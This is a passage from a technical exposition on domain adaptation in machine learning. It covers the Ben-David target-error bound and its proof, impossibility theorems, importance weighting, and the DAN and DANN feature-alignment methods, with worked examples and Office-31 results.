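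Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) generalize this argument in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In classical information theory, no computation on $X$ can increase the information it carries about $Y$. But an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, and it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much better the best predictor in the family can predict $Y$ with $X$ than without it. Computation can increase this usable information, as decryption does. The same reasoning applies to the reviews if $Y$ is the domain. The auto-encoder added no information about the product type but made the existing information usable by a linear classifier.

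The measured distance can also grow because data are limited. A classifier trained on only a few thousand reviews learns little from a phrase found in a handful of them, and features that group related phrases let it learn more from the same reviews. In their 2012 paper, Chen, Xu and colleagues similarly say that the auto-encoder learns a generally better representation, which helps with every task. For instance, it might fill in "dvd player" where a review mentions "blue ray", which helps distinguish an electronics review from a book review but has no bearing on sentiment.

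Neither group measured the total variation distance. It was probably close to 1 from the start, because nearly every review contains some clue to the product. If so, the auto-encoder could hardly have increased the distance. Its training did not reward reducing the distance either, because it was trained to restore the words that identify the product.

### Domain and class along separate directions

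Separation explains how a larger distance can coexist with better transfer. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise for images in a study of contrastive pre-training. This method crops and recolours unlabelled images to make altered copies of each, then trains a network to give copies of the same image similar features and unrelated images different ones.

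Their smallest example has four pictures: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Only the sketches have labels. If an alteration is most likely to change neither a picture's style nor its apparent object, and least likely to change both, the four pictures end up at the corners of a rectangle, with style along one side and object along the other. A classifier that learns to separate the two sketches then uses only the object direction, so it also classifies both photographs correctly.

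If alterations turn a clock sketch into a butterfly photograph more often than into a clock photograph, the two photographs can swap places, and the same classifier then gets both wrong. A linear classifier separates sketches from photographs perfectly in either arrangement, so the proxy A-distance is 2 whether the target risk is 0 or 1. Shen and colleagues extend the favourable case to many classes and images. They prove that, in a random model of the alterations, a linear classifier trained on the source features makes few errors on the target, although another linear classifier can still distinguish the domains.

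They also compared two kinds of training on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. SwAV, a contrastive method, ignores the domain, while the other method trains the features so that the domain is hard to tell from them. They measured how often a classifier confused pictures of the same object from two styles. The last column gives accuracy on the target style.

| Features on DomainNet | Error in telling styles apart | Corresponding distance | Target accuracy |
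|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide the domain | 13.6% | 1.45 | 45.8% |
| SwAV | 7.5% | 1.70 | 44.9% |

Accuracy was almost the same, although the styles were much easier to tell apart with SwAV. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose source and target contain different kinds of the same 17 animals, SwAV had both the larger distance and the higher accuracy, 75.1% against 71.3%. For raw DomainNet pictures the error was 27.4%, a distance of 0.91, so learned features again made the domains more distinct. That figure is less reliable because Shen and colleagues trained the classifiers from scratch on little data, and a better classifier might have found more differences in the pixels.

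To check for separation, they compared the weights of linear classifiers for the class with those of linear classifiers for the domain. The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02, but so are two random directions in a space of so many dimensions, so this alone is weak evidence. Classifiers for the same class, one trained on the source and one on the target, provide stronger evidence. Their cosine was 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17, far above chance but well below 1, which fits an incomplete separation.

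### Domain information in large pretrained models

The features of models trained on far more data still contain information about the domain. Shen and colleagues found that CLIP's features could be used to tell DomainNet's styles apart with an error of only 4.6%, a distance of 1.82. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), a study of large models for tissue images, reports that a classifier can learn from the models' features which institution a slide came from, and that differences in staining do not fully account for this. In that study, however, performance on diagnostic tasks dropped significantly under shift. Features can reveal the domain whether or not a model transfers well.

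*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes a case of partial transfer. The researchers rendered scenes in two visual styles and trained linear probes on the features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, to predict the variables behind each scene. A probe trained on one style and applied to the other gave numbers on the wrong scale, because the size of the features differs between the styles. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.38 with the true values in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other, against 0.07 and 0.10 for an untrained network. After the researchers rescaled the probe's output using labels for half of the data from the new style, it explained 16% and 31% of the variation. The probe could not simply ignore style, because style changed the scale of the features that carried the content.

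## The bound on target error, and an example in which it guarantees nothing

The growing distance between product types in the review results doesn't contradict the theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which sets an upper bound on target risk, because the bound can rise while the risk falls. The results do raise the question of how useful such a bound is, and the 2015 claim that the remaining discrepancy leaves target risk unbounded depends on the answer.

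### Differences that a classifier can detect

In the simplest bound, the target risk of any classifier exceeds its source risk by at most twice the total variation distance between the source and target distributions, plus a term for how much the two labelling rules disagree. This bound is useless for product reviews, because the distance is probably close to 1 and no risk can exceed 1. A finite sample is also not enough to estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions.

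Ben-David and colleagues therefore fix a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers in advance, such as all linear classifiers on 5,000 words, and count only the differences that some member of the class can detect. The H-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P_S}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim P_T}[h(x)=1]\Big|,$$

where "sup" stands for the largest value that the classifiers in the class reach or approach. It runs from 0 to 2, and the proxy A-distance of the review experiments is an estimate of it.

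A bound on errors needs a slightly different quantity. If one classifier is nearly always right in both domains, the errors of another classifier are roughly the inputs on which the two disagree. So the sets that matter are the disagreements between pairs of classifiers, and the class of all such sets has the name $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P_S}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim P_T}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

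A threshold classifier on a line outputs 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between their cuts, and no single threshold can pick out an interval in the middle of the line. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) used the H-divergence in the original version of the theorem, although the proof compares sets on which classifiers disagree. The later paper corrected this.

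The last ingredient is the joint error. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the lowest sum of source and target risk. Then

$$\lambda = R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*).$$

If λ is large, no classifier in the class serves both domains well.

### The bound and its proof

For every classifier $h$ in the class,

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda .$$

$R_S(h,h')$ is the probability that $h$ and $h'$ disagree on a source input, and $R_T(h,h')$ is the probability that they disagree on a target input. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, which holds here because if two answers differ, any third answer must differ from at least one of them.

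1. Where $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or $h$ disagrees with $h^*$. So $R_T(h)\le R_T(h^*)+R_T(h,h^*)$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, the two classifiers disagree at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ more often in the target than in the source. So $R_T(h,h^*)\le R_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$.
3. Where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So $R_S(h,h^*)\le R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$.
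4. Putting these together leaves $R_S(h)$, half the divergence, and $R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)$, which is λ.

In the conditional-shift spam example from the first section, half of each user's mail has a link, so the divergence is 0 and the shift affects the bound only through λ. Marking mail with a link as spam has a risk of 0.10 in the source and 0.40 in the target. No rule has a lower total, so λ is 0.50 and the bound for this rule is 0.10 + 0 + 0.50 = 0.60.

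In the covariate-shift example, 20% of the source mail and 60% of the target mail has a link, so half the divergence is 0.40. The same filter has a risk of 0.14 on the source and 0.22 on the target, so λ is 0.36. The bound is $0.14+0.40+0.36=0.90$, about four times the true target risk. It is loose partly because it counts the source risk twice, once by itself and once in λ.

### What data can supply

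In practice the divergence has to come from samples, which adds a term for sampling error. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if one uses the divergence between the samples and adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 5,000 words, $v$ is 5,001. With 4,000 reviews from each domain and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is about 19, for a risk that cannot exceed 1. Pushing it below 0.1 would take more than 300 million reviews of each kind. Nobody uses the theorem to compute a guarantee for a model of this size. Researchers use it as advice about which quantities to keep small.

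Source risk is easy to estimate from labelled source data. The divergence is harder to estimate, even with unlimited unlabelled data, because finding the best classifier for telling the domains apart is computationally intractable, including for linear classifiers. Researchers train a good classifier instead, so their estimate tends to be too low, and the 2006 paper notes that a bound computed from it is no longer a valid upper limit on target risk.

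λ cannot be computed from unlabelled data, however much there is, because it depends on the target labels. The 2006 paper acknowledges that one can construct tasks in which a classifier fits the source perfectly and fails in the target, but it expresses the belief that such examples "do not occur for realistic domain adaptation problems" if the hypothesis class is rich enough. The guarantees discussed below depend on whether that belief is right for the task at hand.

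One of their experiments suggests how much λ can matter. They trained a program on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal to tag each word with its part of speech, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features: about 3 million original yes-or-no features, 200 random combinations of those, and 200 combinations from a method called structural correspondence learning. That method picks features that are frequent in both kinds of text and describes each of the other features by how often it occurs with these.

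| Features | Training loss on the source | Proxy A-distance | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

The training loss plus half the distance is about 0.90 for the original features and 0.37 for the random ones, yet the random ones produced more than twice the error. This comparison is rough because the training loss is not an error rate. Mixing features at random hid most of the grammatical information along with the domain. A classifier on such features does badly in both domains. This raises λ, which the table does not report.

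### Six points between six points

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which λ makes up nearly all of the bound. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line are numbered 0 to 11. The target consists of the six even points, all labelled 1, and the source consists of the six odd points, all labelled 0. The hypothesis class is the set of thresholds, which output 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right.

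- **Source risk.** A cut at the far left makes the classifier answer 0 everywhere, so its source risk is 0.
- **Divergence.** Source and target points alternate, so any interval contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. One point is a sixth of a domain, so the divergence is $2\times\tfrac16=\tfrac13$.
- **Joint error.** Place the cut just after point 0. The source risk is still 0 and the target risk is 5/6. Moving the cut past the next source point raises the source risk by 1/6, and moving it past the next target point lowers the target risk by 1/6. The sum goes back and forth between 1 and 5/6, so λ is 5/6.

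The bound for the classifier that always answers 0 is $0+\tfrac16+\tfrac56=1$, which guarantees nothing because every classifier has a risk of at most 1. The classifier's true target risk is also 1, since it gets every target point wrong. Every step of the proof is an equality in this example, so no better argument could lower the bound for this classifier. A cut between points 0 and 1 fits the source equally well and gets one target point right. The constants here come from counting the points, and those printed in the 2010 paper are rougher.

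With $n$ points in each domain, the divergence is $2/n$ and λ is $1-1/n$, so the bound is again 1. With a thousand points in each domain, the divergence is only 0.002, but the best source classifier still has a target risk of 1.

A richer class does not improve the bound here. Suppose $\mathcal H$ also contains the rule that answers 1 on even points and 0 on odd ones. That rule is right everywhere, so λ falls to 0. But it disagrees with the always-0 classifier on every target point and on no source point, so the divergence rises to 2, and half of it is 1. This increase cancels the fall in λ and leaves the bound unchanged. The example matters for deep networks because they are very flexible classifiers.

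### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid this problem by studying the unlabelled target data, even under covariate shift. Their two theorems concern different pairs of assumptions.

- Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice.
- Covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice.

In each theorem, for any ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution with the following property. For every algorithm and every sample size, the target can be labelled so that covariate shift holds, the divergence (or λ, in the other theorem) is below ε, and the algorithm's target risk is at least ½ with probability at least ½. The theorem about small divergence holds for any class with finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. The theorem about small λ requires a class that contains a nested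 family of sets, as thresholds and linear classifiers do.

The source points are odd and all labelled 0, and the target points are even and unlabelled. Consider two possible labellings, one in which every target point is a 1 and another in which every target point is a 0. Both agree with the source labels and satisfy covariate shift, because no point belongs to both domains. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. Each of the classifier's predictions on a target point is wrong under exactly one labelling, so its two target risks add up to 1, and at least one of them is at least ½. This holds for every sample, so under at least one of the two labellings, the target risk is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

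Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it only constrains inputs that occur in both domains. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, as with photographs or reviews, the same input hardly ever appears twice, so the assumption cannot be disproved from the data.

The original theorem does give a guarantee when the divergence and λ are both small. The 2015 claim is therefore half right about guarantees. The theorem about small λ proves that if a large discrepancy remains, a learner may have no guarantee even when one classifier would do well on both domains. But by the theorem about small divergence, reducing the discrepancy to almost nothing may still leave the learner without a guarantee unless λ is also small.

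### Re-weighting the source data

A popular way to reduce the discrepancy is to change how much each source example counts in training, without changing its inputs. If the target has three times as much mail with links as the source, each source e-mail with a link counts three times as much. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing the weights that bring the weighted source sample as close as possible to the target sample, and showed how to find them by linear programming. For thresholds on a line, each source point receives the share of target points that lie between it and the next source point. Weights can't help in a region that has target points but no source points. If 30% of the target sample falls in an interval without source points, a discrepancy of at least 0.3 remains.

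Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two tasks that look the same to the learner but on which re-weighting has opposite effects. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the source inputs above 0.9 and predicts label 0 for every target input. After re-weighting, only the source inputs above 0.9 count, and they all have label 1, so the best threshold moves to the right end, at 1, and the prediction for every target input becomes label 1.

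| Training | Target risk if all target labels are 1 | Target risk if all target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source data as they are | 1 | 0 |
| Source data after re-weighting | 0 | 1 |

Before re-weighting, the divergence is 1.8 for both tasks, and λ is 0.2 for the first column and 0.1 for the second. The bound exceeds 1 in both, so it gives no basis for choosing a method. Re-weighting reduces the divergence to 0 in both, but λ falls to 0 in one task and rises to 1 in the other. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, makes the general point that re-weighting can raise the joint error arbitrarily and that the learner cannot detect this.

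The task on which re-weighting fails violates covariate shift, since inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The proof of the theorem about small λ removes this objection by alternating source and target points in the top interval, as in the twelve-point example. No input then has two labels, but the learner still cannot tell the tasks apart.

### What "unbounded" can mean

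With right-or-wrong scoring, the error rate cannot exceed 1, so "unbounded" risk in the 2015 claim means risk with no useful limit, as in the example of the twelve points. With two classes, even a limit of 0.5 is of little use, because random guessing has an expected error of 0.5.

Risk can grow without limit if the loss, the penalty for a single mistake, has no upper limit. Suppose a model learns $y=x$ from inputs between 0 and 1, but in the target domain $y$ stays at 1 for all inputs above 1. At $x=1000$ the squared error is $999^2$, nearly a million, and it keeps growing with $x$. Most classification networks train on the log loss, which also has no upper limit. It is 13.8 when a network gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, and it grows as that probability shrinks.

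Mansour and colleagues extended the theory to such losses. Their discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between the average loss of one model measured against the other in the source and in the target:

$$\mathrm{disc}(P_S,P_T)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|R_S(h,h')-R_T(h,h')\big|.$$

For right-or-wrong scoring it equals half the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as the absolute error does and the squared error does not, then

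$$R_T(h)\le R_T(h_T^*)+R_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}(P_S,P_T)+R_S(h_S^*,h_T^*),$$

where $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ are the best models in the class for the source and for the target.

This bound replaces λ with two other terms, the risk of the best target model and the disagreement between the best source and target models, which also depend on target labels. In the covariate-shift example with the spam filters, the same filter is best for both users, so the bound is $0.22+0+0.40+0=0.62$ instead of 0.90. For the twelve points it is $0+0+\tfrac16+\tfrac56=1$, as before. Mansour and colleagues note that the older bound can be three times as large in extreme cases, though neither bound is always smaller.

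A separate result covers squared error, for methods that fit smooth functions with a penalty on complexity. It assumes that the true target rule belongs to the class of functions being fitted and that the source labels follow that rule. Under these assumptions, the losses of a model trained on the source and one trained on the target differ at every input by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the discrepancy.

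Re-weighting can also fail for reasons unrelated to λ. The standard importance weight of an input is $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$. Under covariate shift, the weighted average loss on source data equals the target risk on average, however different the domains, as long as the source covers every input that occurs in the target. But *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) explains that this weighted average can be very unstable. Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with the same centre, and their standard deviations are 1 and 10. The most extreme of $m$ source points lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ from the centre and receives a weight of the order of $m^{0.99}$. With 5,000 points, its weight is roughly 460, compared with 0.1 for a point at the centre, so it counts as much as 4,600 central points.

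In an experiment with points in the plane, the source curves were 0.3 times as wide as the target's. After 5,000 training examples, the error was still close to 50% and varied greatly from run to run. With a ratio of 0.75, learning succeeded quickly. In theory, the dividing line is a ratio of about 0.71, above which the average squared weight is finite. Cortes and colleagues prove that the estimates converge above this ratio, though at a rate of $m^{-3/8}$ instead of the usual $m^{-1/2}$. They assume that the learner knows the weights, which in practice it must estimate.

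Weights without an upper limit are not always a problem. A blog post, *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), gives an example with two normal distributions of equal width whose centres are 0.05 standard deviations apart. The weight has no upper limit, but three standard deviations out it is still only 1.16. The average squared weight is 1.0025, because very large weights occur only for inputs that are extremely rare in both domains.

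### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The two-labelling argument works because the target points carry no information about their labels. Any assumption that links the target points to the source points weakens the argument.

Overlap between the source and target distributions links their errors most directly. Suppose covariate shift holds and no input is more than $M$ times as likely in the target as in the source. Then each mistake counts at most $M$ times as much in the target, so $R_T(h)\le M\,R_S(h)$. In the covariate-shift example with spam filters, $M$ is 3 because links occur in 60% of the mail instead of 20%. The bound is 0.42, which is much closer to the true risk of 0.22 than either earlier figure and does not depend on λ. For the twelve points, $M$ is infinite, so this bound guarantees nothing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the converse as a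 proposition: if the source never produces inputs from some region, two target tasks can agree on all source data and disagree in that region.

Assuming smoothness also links the source and target domains. If the probability of label 1 can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it can differ by at most $Ls$ between neighbouring points a distance $s$ apart. The alternating labels of the twelve points need $L\ge 1/s$, so assuming a smaller $L$ rules out the example. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, reports that for models that fit smooth functions, ordinary training on the source controls the target error without re-weighting if the density ratio is bounded and the true function belongs to the smooth class.

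Pseudo-labelling, in which a model trained on source data provides provisional labels for the target inputs, can still work when the density ratio between target and source is unbounded. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) gives a sharp bound for this method under covariate shift. The bound depends on an effective sample size, which is far smaller than the actual one when the target varies most in directions where the source hardly varies. If the density ratio is at most $M$, then $n$ source examples are about as useful as $n/M$ target examples, and the method achieves this without knowing $M$.

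These results leave open how to tell whether a real task is smooth or its domains overlap. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under covariate shift, a guarantee requires either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

A few target labels avoid the problem of unverifiable assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives a weight $\alpha$ to the error on labelled target data and $1-\alpha$ to the error on source data. The weighted risk differs from the target risk by at most

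$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda\right).$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the twelve-point example is much less of a problem, since the difference is at most 0.1. But the estimate of target error now comes from few examples and is noisy, so the best $\alpha$ depends on how much data there is from each domain. On product reviews, intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than using only one domain or weighting all examples equally.

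*Rural Readiness* (2026) studies learning from several source domains when an adversary picks the target. In this worst case, labelled target examples do not reduce the amount of source data needed until there are enough of them to learn the task from the target alone. That number grows with the VC dimension and with one over the square of the permitted error. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) instead analyses linear causal models in which the shift takes a restricted form, and fine-tunes from several models already adapted to the target. The two results are consistent if knowledge of how the domains differ is what makes a few labels useful.

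### Learners that may refuse

Another line of work lets the learner refuse to predict. In testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a classifier with a guarantee or rejects the whole target sample. It must accept if the two input distributions are the same. In PQ learning, the algorithm rejects individual inputs instead. It may reject only a small share of source inputs, and it must rarely accept a target input and misclassify it.

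In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for either model can be converted into one for the other. When the coarse learner rejects a target sample, it has found a difference between the domains. Their method amplifies this difference until it divides the inputs into regions, then refuses to predict in regions that consist almost entirely of target inputs. The equivalence implies that, without such assumptions, learning even linear classifiers in either model is at least as hard as a problem in learning logical formulas that had been open for decades when they wrote. An algorithm avoids this obstacle if, before seeing the target, it can request labels for inputs it chooses.

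Assumptions about the training data also help. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives algorithms for learning networks under shift. When the training distribution is bounded, they run about as fast as the best known algorithms for learning without shift.

These guarantees still contain λ unless one assumes that a single classifier in the class is right in both domains. Without that assumption, an accepted classifier may have a target risk of up to λ plus the lowest source risk in the class. For the twelve points this sum is 5/6, so a learner could satisfy the guarantee while accepting a classifier that is wrong on five out of six target points.

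Stavropoulos removed the source-risk term in November 2026. The learner looks for a predictor, usually a randomised one, that disagrees with each classifier in the class no more often on source inputs than the true labels do. Its target risk is then at most λ plus a discrepancy and a small allowance for sampling. In the spam example with covariate shift, one such predictor marks mail with a link as spam with probability 0.7 and other mail with probability 0.1. The bound on its target risk is 0.60, lower than the ordinary filter's 0.90, but its actual target risk is 0.32, higher than the ordinary filter's 0.22. A tighter bound therefore does not ensure a lower risk. λ remains in the bound because it is unavoidable in the worst case.

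Rosenfeld and Garg took a more practical approach in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). A classifier's target risk is its source risk plus the change, from source to target, in how often it disagrees with the true labels. Because the target labels are unknown, Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the first on source data and disagrees with it on target data as much as possible. If the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic, replacing the true labels with the critic in this sum gives an upper bound on target risk that is computable from unlabelled target data.

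The bound now relies on this assumption, as it earlier relied on λ being small. In the twelve-point example, the worst threshold critic disagrees with the always-0 classifier on one target point and no source points, so the method would report a limit of 1/6 on the classifier's target risk, which is actually 1. A critic from a large neural network class would do better, but only if training finds it. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the losses used to train such critics can favour the wrong critic even with unlimited data, and a weak critic makes the reported limit too low.

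## Aligning the upper layers on office photographs

The bound suggests a training recipe: keep the source risk low and make the source and target features hard to tell apart. Long and colleagues built such a method in the same 2015 paper that contains the claim. Their Deep Adaptation Network (DAN) starts from AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, which has already learned to classify ImageNet. They then train it on labelled source photographs and unlabelled target photographs, and treat its layers differently:

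- Layers 1 to 3 stay frozen.
- Layers 4 and 5 train further on the labelled source photographs.
- Layers 6 to 8 train on them too, but with a penalty for any difference between source and target features. Layer 8 is the classifier for the new classes. It starts from random weights and learns ten times as fast as the others.

The split follows Yosinski's layer experiment, although the classes changed there and stay the same here.

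### The maximum mean discrepancy

The penalty needs a measure of difference that training can compute from samples and reduce in small steps. DAN uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on a kernel, a function that scores how close two feature vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\gamma}$. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the width $\gamma$ sets how fast. If $s,s'$ are independent draws from the source and $t,t'$ from the target, then

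$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(s,s')+\mathbb E\,k(t,t')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(s,t).$$

This is the average closeness within the source plus the average closeness within the target, minus twice the average closeness across the two domains. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest gap between a function's source average and its target average, among all functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm is a number that grows as a function gets larger or steeper.

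Suppose a feature is a single number, which in the source is −1 or 1 with equal probability and in the target is always 0. Both averages are 0, so comparing averages would reveal nothing. With $\gamma=1$, two source draws agree half of the time and otherwise lie 2 apart, so their average closeness is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12e^{-4}=0.509$. Two target draws always agree, which gives 1. A source and a target draw always lie 1 apart, which gives $e^{-1}=0.368$. So

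$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=0.509+1-2\times0.368=0.773.$$

With $\gamma=100$ the same two distributions have an MMD² of only 0.0003, because a kernel that wide hardly distinguishes 0 from 1. Since nobody knows the right width in advance, DAN mixes 33 Gaussian kernels, with widths from 1/256 to 256 times a typical distance in the training data. During training it alternates between adjusting the mixture to maximize the discrepancy relative to the variance of its estimate and adjusting the network to reduce the discrepancy.

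The network minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(x_i,y_i)\;+\;\rho\sum_{\ell=6}^{8}\mathrm{MMD}^2_\ell ,$$

where $J$ is the log loss on a labelled source photograph, $\mathrm{MMD}_\ell$ compares the source and target features at layer $\ell$, and $\rho$ is the penalty weight. The target photographs enter only through the penalty.

Comparing every pair of photographs would take time proportional to the square of their number. Long and colleagues use groups of two source and two target photographs instead, and average

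$$k(s_1,s_2)+k(t_1,t_2)-k(s_1,t_2)-k(s_2,t_1)$$

over the groups. In the example above, this is 1.264 when the two source draws agree and 0.282 when they differ, which averages to 0.773 again.

### Results on Office-31

Office-31 contains 4,652 photographs, by Long and colleagues' count, of objects in 31 classes. They come from three domains: product pictures from Amazon's website, webcam pictures, and pictures from a digital SLR camera (DSLR). The table gives the percentage of target photographs that each method classified correctly. "One aligned layer" is an earlier method by Tzeng and colleagues that inserts an extra layer below the classifier and uses a single kernel to align it across domains.

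| Source → target | Plain network | One aligned layer | DAN with one kernel | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Webcam | 61.6 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 63.8 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 51.1 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 49.8 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| DSLR → Webcam | 95.4 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 70.1 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 72.9 |

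Alignment adds 2.8 points to the average accuracy of the plain network, which trains on the source photographs without any penalty. Two-fifths of that gain comes from Amazon to Webcam. From DSLR to Amazon, the error falls from 48.9% to 46.0%, so about 94% of it remains. Webcam and DSLR pictures are so similar that alignment can gain little between them. The deep features mattered far more than the alignment, since an older method that reduces the MMD without a deep network had an average accuracy of 27.3%.

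Using several kernels on a single layer gave 71.1% or 71.3%, depending on the layer, and using one kernel on all three layers gave 71.5%. Either change alone produced roughly half of the full gain. On a related benchmark with ten classes and a fourth domain from Caltech-256, the average over six further transfers rose from 84.0% to 87.3%.

A few target labels raised accuracy much more than the penalty did. In a separate comparison that used only a sample of the source photographs, DAN reached 66.0% from Amazon to Webcam without target labels and 85.7% with three labelled webcam pictures per class. The one-layer method rose from 59.4% to 84.1%. The 93 labelled pictures reduced DAN's lead from 6.6 points to 1.6.

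Long and colleagues also measured the proxy A-distance on two transfers, Amazon to Webcam and Caltech to Webcam. They trained a kernel classifier to tell source from target using raw images, the plain network's features or DAN's features. The distance was smallest for the raw images and largest for the plain network's features. Alignment therefore undid part of the increase that the deep network had caused. Learned features had increased the distance for product reviews too. The raw-image figure may be too low, because a classifier trained on so few photographs probably misses many differences between pixels. The bound does not guarantee that DAN's features transfer better, because λ may have grown as the distance shrank, although Long and colleagues write that the smaller distance "guarantees more transferable features".

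They then varied the penalty weight from 0.1 to 2 on the same two transfers. Accuracy rose and then fell. To choose the weight without target labels, they used the source classifier's error together with the error of a domain classifier, which distinguishes source data from target data.

### Alignment as a game

MMD is a fixed formula. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, replace it with a domain classifier that learns at the same time as the rest of the network. Their method, DANN, has three parts: a feature extractor $G_f$, a label predictor $G_y$ that works on the features, and a domain classifier $G_d$ that works on the same features. With $\rho$ again as the penalty weight, the objective is

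$$E=\text{label loss on source}-\rho\,\big(\text{domain loss on source}+\text{domain loss on target}\big).$$

The extractor and the label predictor are trained to minimise $E$, and the domain classifier is trained to maximise it. The domain classifier learns to identify each picture's origin, while the extractor learns features that make the origin hard to identify but are still useful for predicting labels.

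1. Draw 64 labelled source pictures and 64 unlabelled target pictures, and compute their features.
2. Compute the label loss on the source pictures and the domain loss on all 128.
3. Change the domain classifier so that its loss falls.
4. Send the correction back towards the extractor with its sign reversed, so that the extractor changes in the direction that raises the domain loss.
5. Change the extractor and the label predictor so that the label loss falls.

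A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier passes features forward unchanged and multiplies gradients by a negative number on the way back. Ordinary training software can then train the two against each other in one pass. If the features reveal nothing about the domain, the classifier can do no better than give each domain a probability of one half.

Ganin and colleagues tested the adversarial penalty on a small example. The source was two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and the target was the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified part of the rotated figure, while the same network with the penalty classified both figures perfectly. The researchers also trained a domain classifier on the ordinary network's features without letting it change them. Most of that network's hidden units encoded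 roughly the angle of rotation, and the penalty prevented such units from forming.

On Office-31, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% on Amazon to Webcam, from 96.1% to 96.4% on DSLR to Webcam, and from 97.8% to 99.2% on Webcam to DSLR. The plain network's 64.2% is 2.6 points above the AlexNet accuracy that Long and colleagues report for the same transfer. That gap is nearly as large as DAN's average gain, so small differences between papers on this benchmark mean little. Ganin and colleagues also list DAN at 64.5% on Amazon to Webcam, apparently from an earlier version of the DAN paper, while the conference version reports 68.5%.

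The source was handwritten digits, and the target was the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Accuracy on the target rose from 52% to 77%. A network trained on labelled target digits reached 96%, so 19 points of the original 44-point gap remained.

### Why some discrepancy survives

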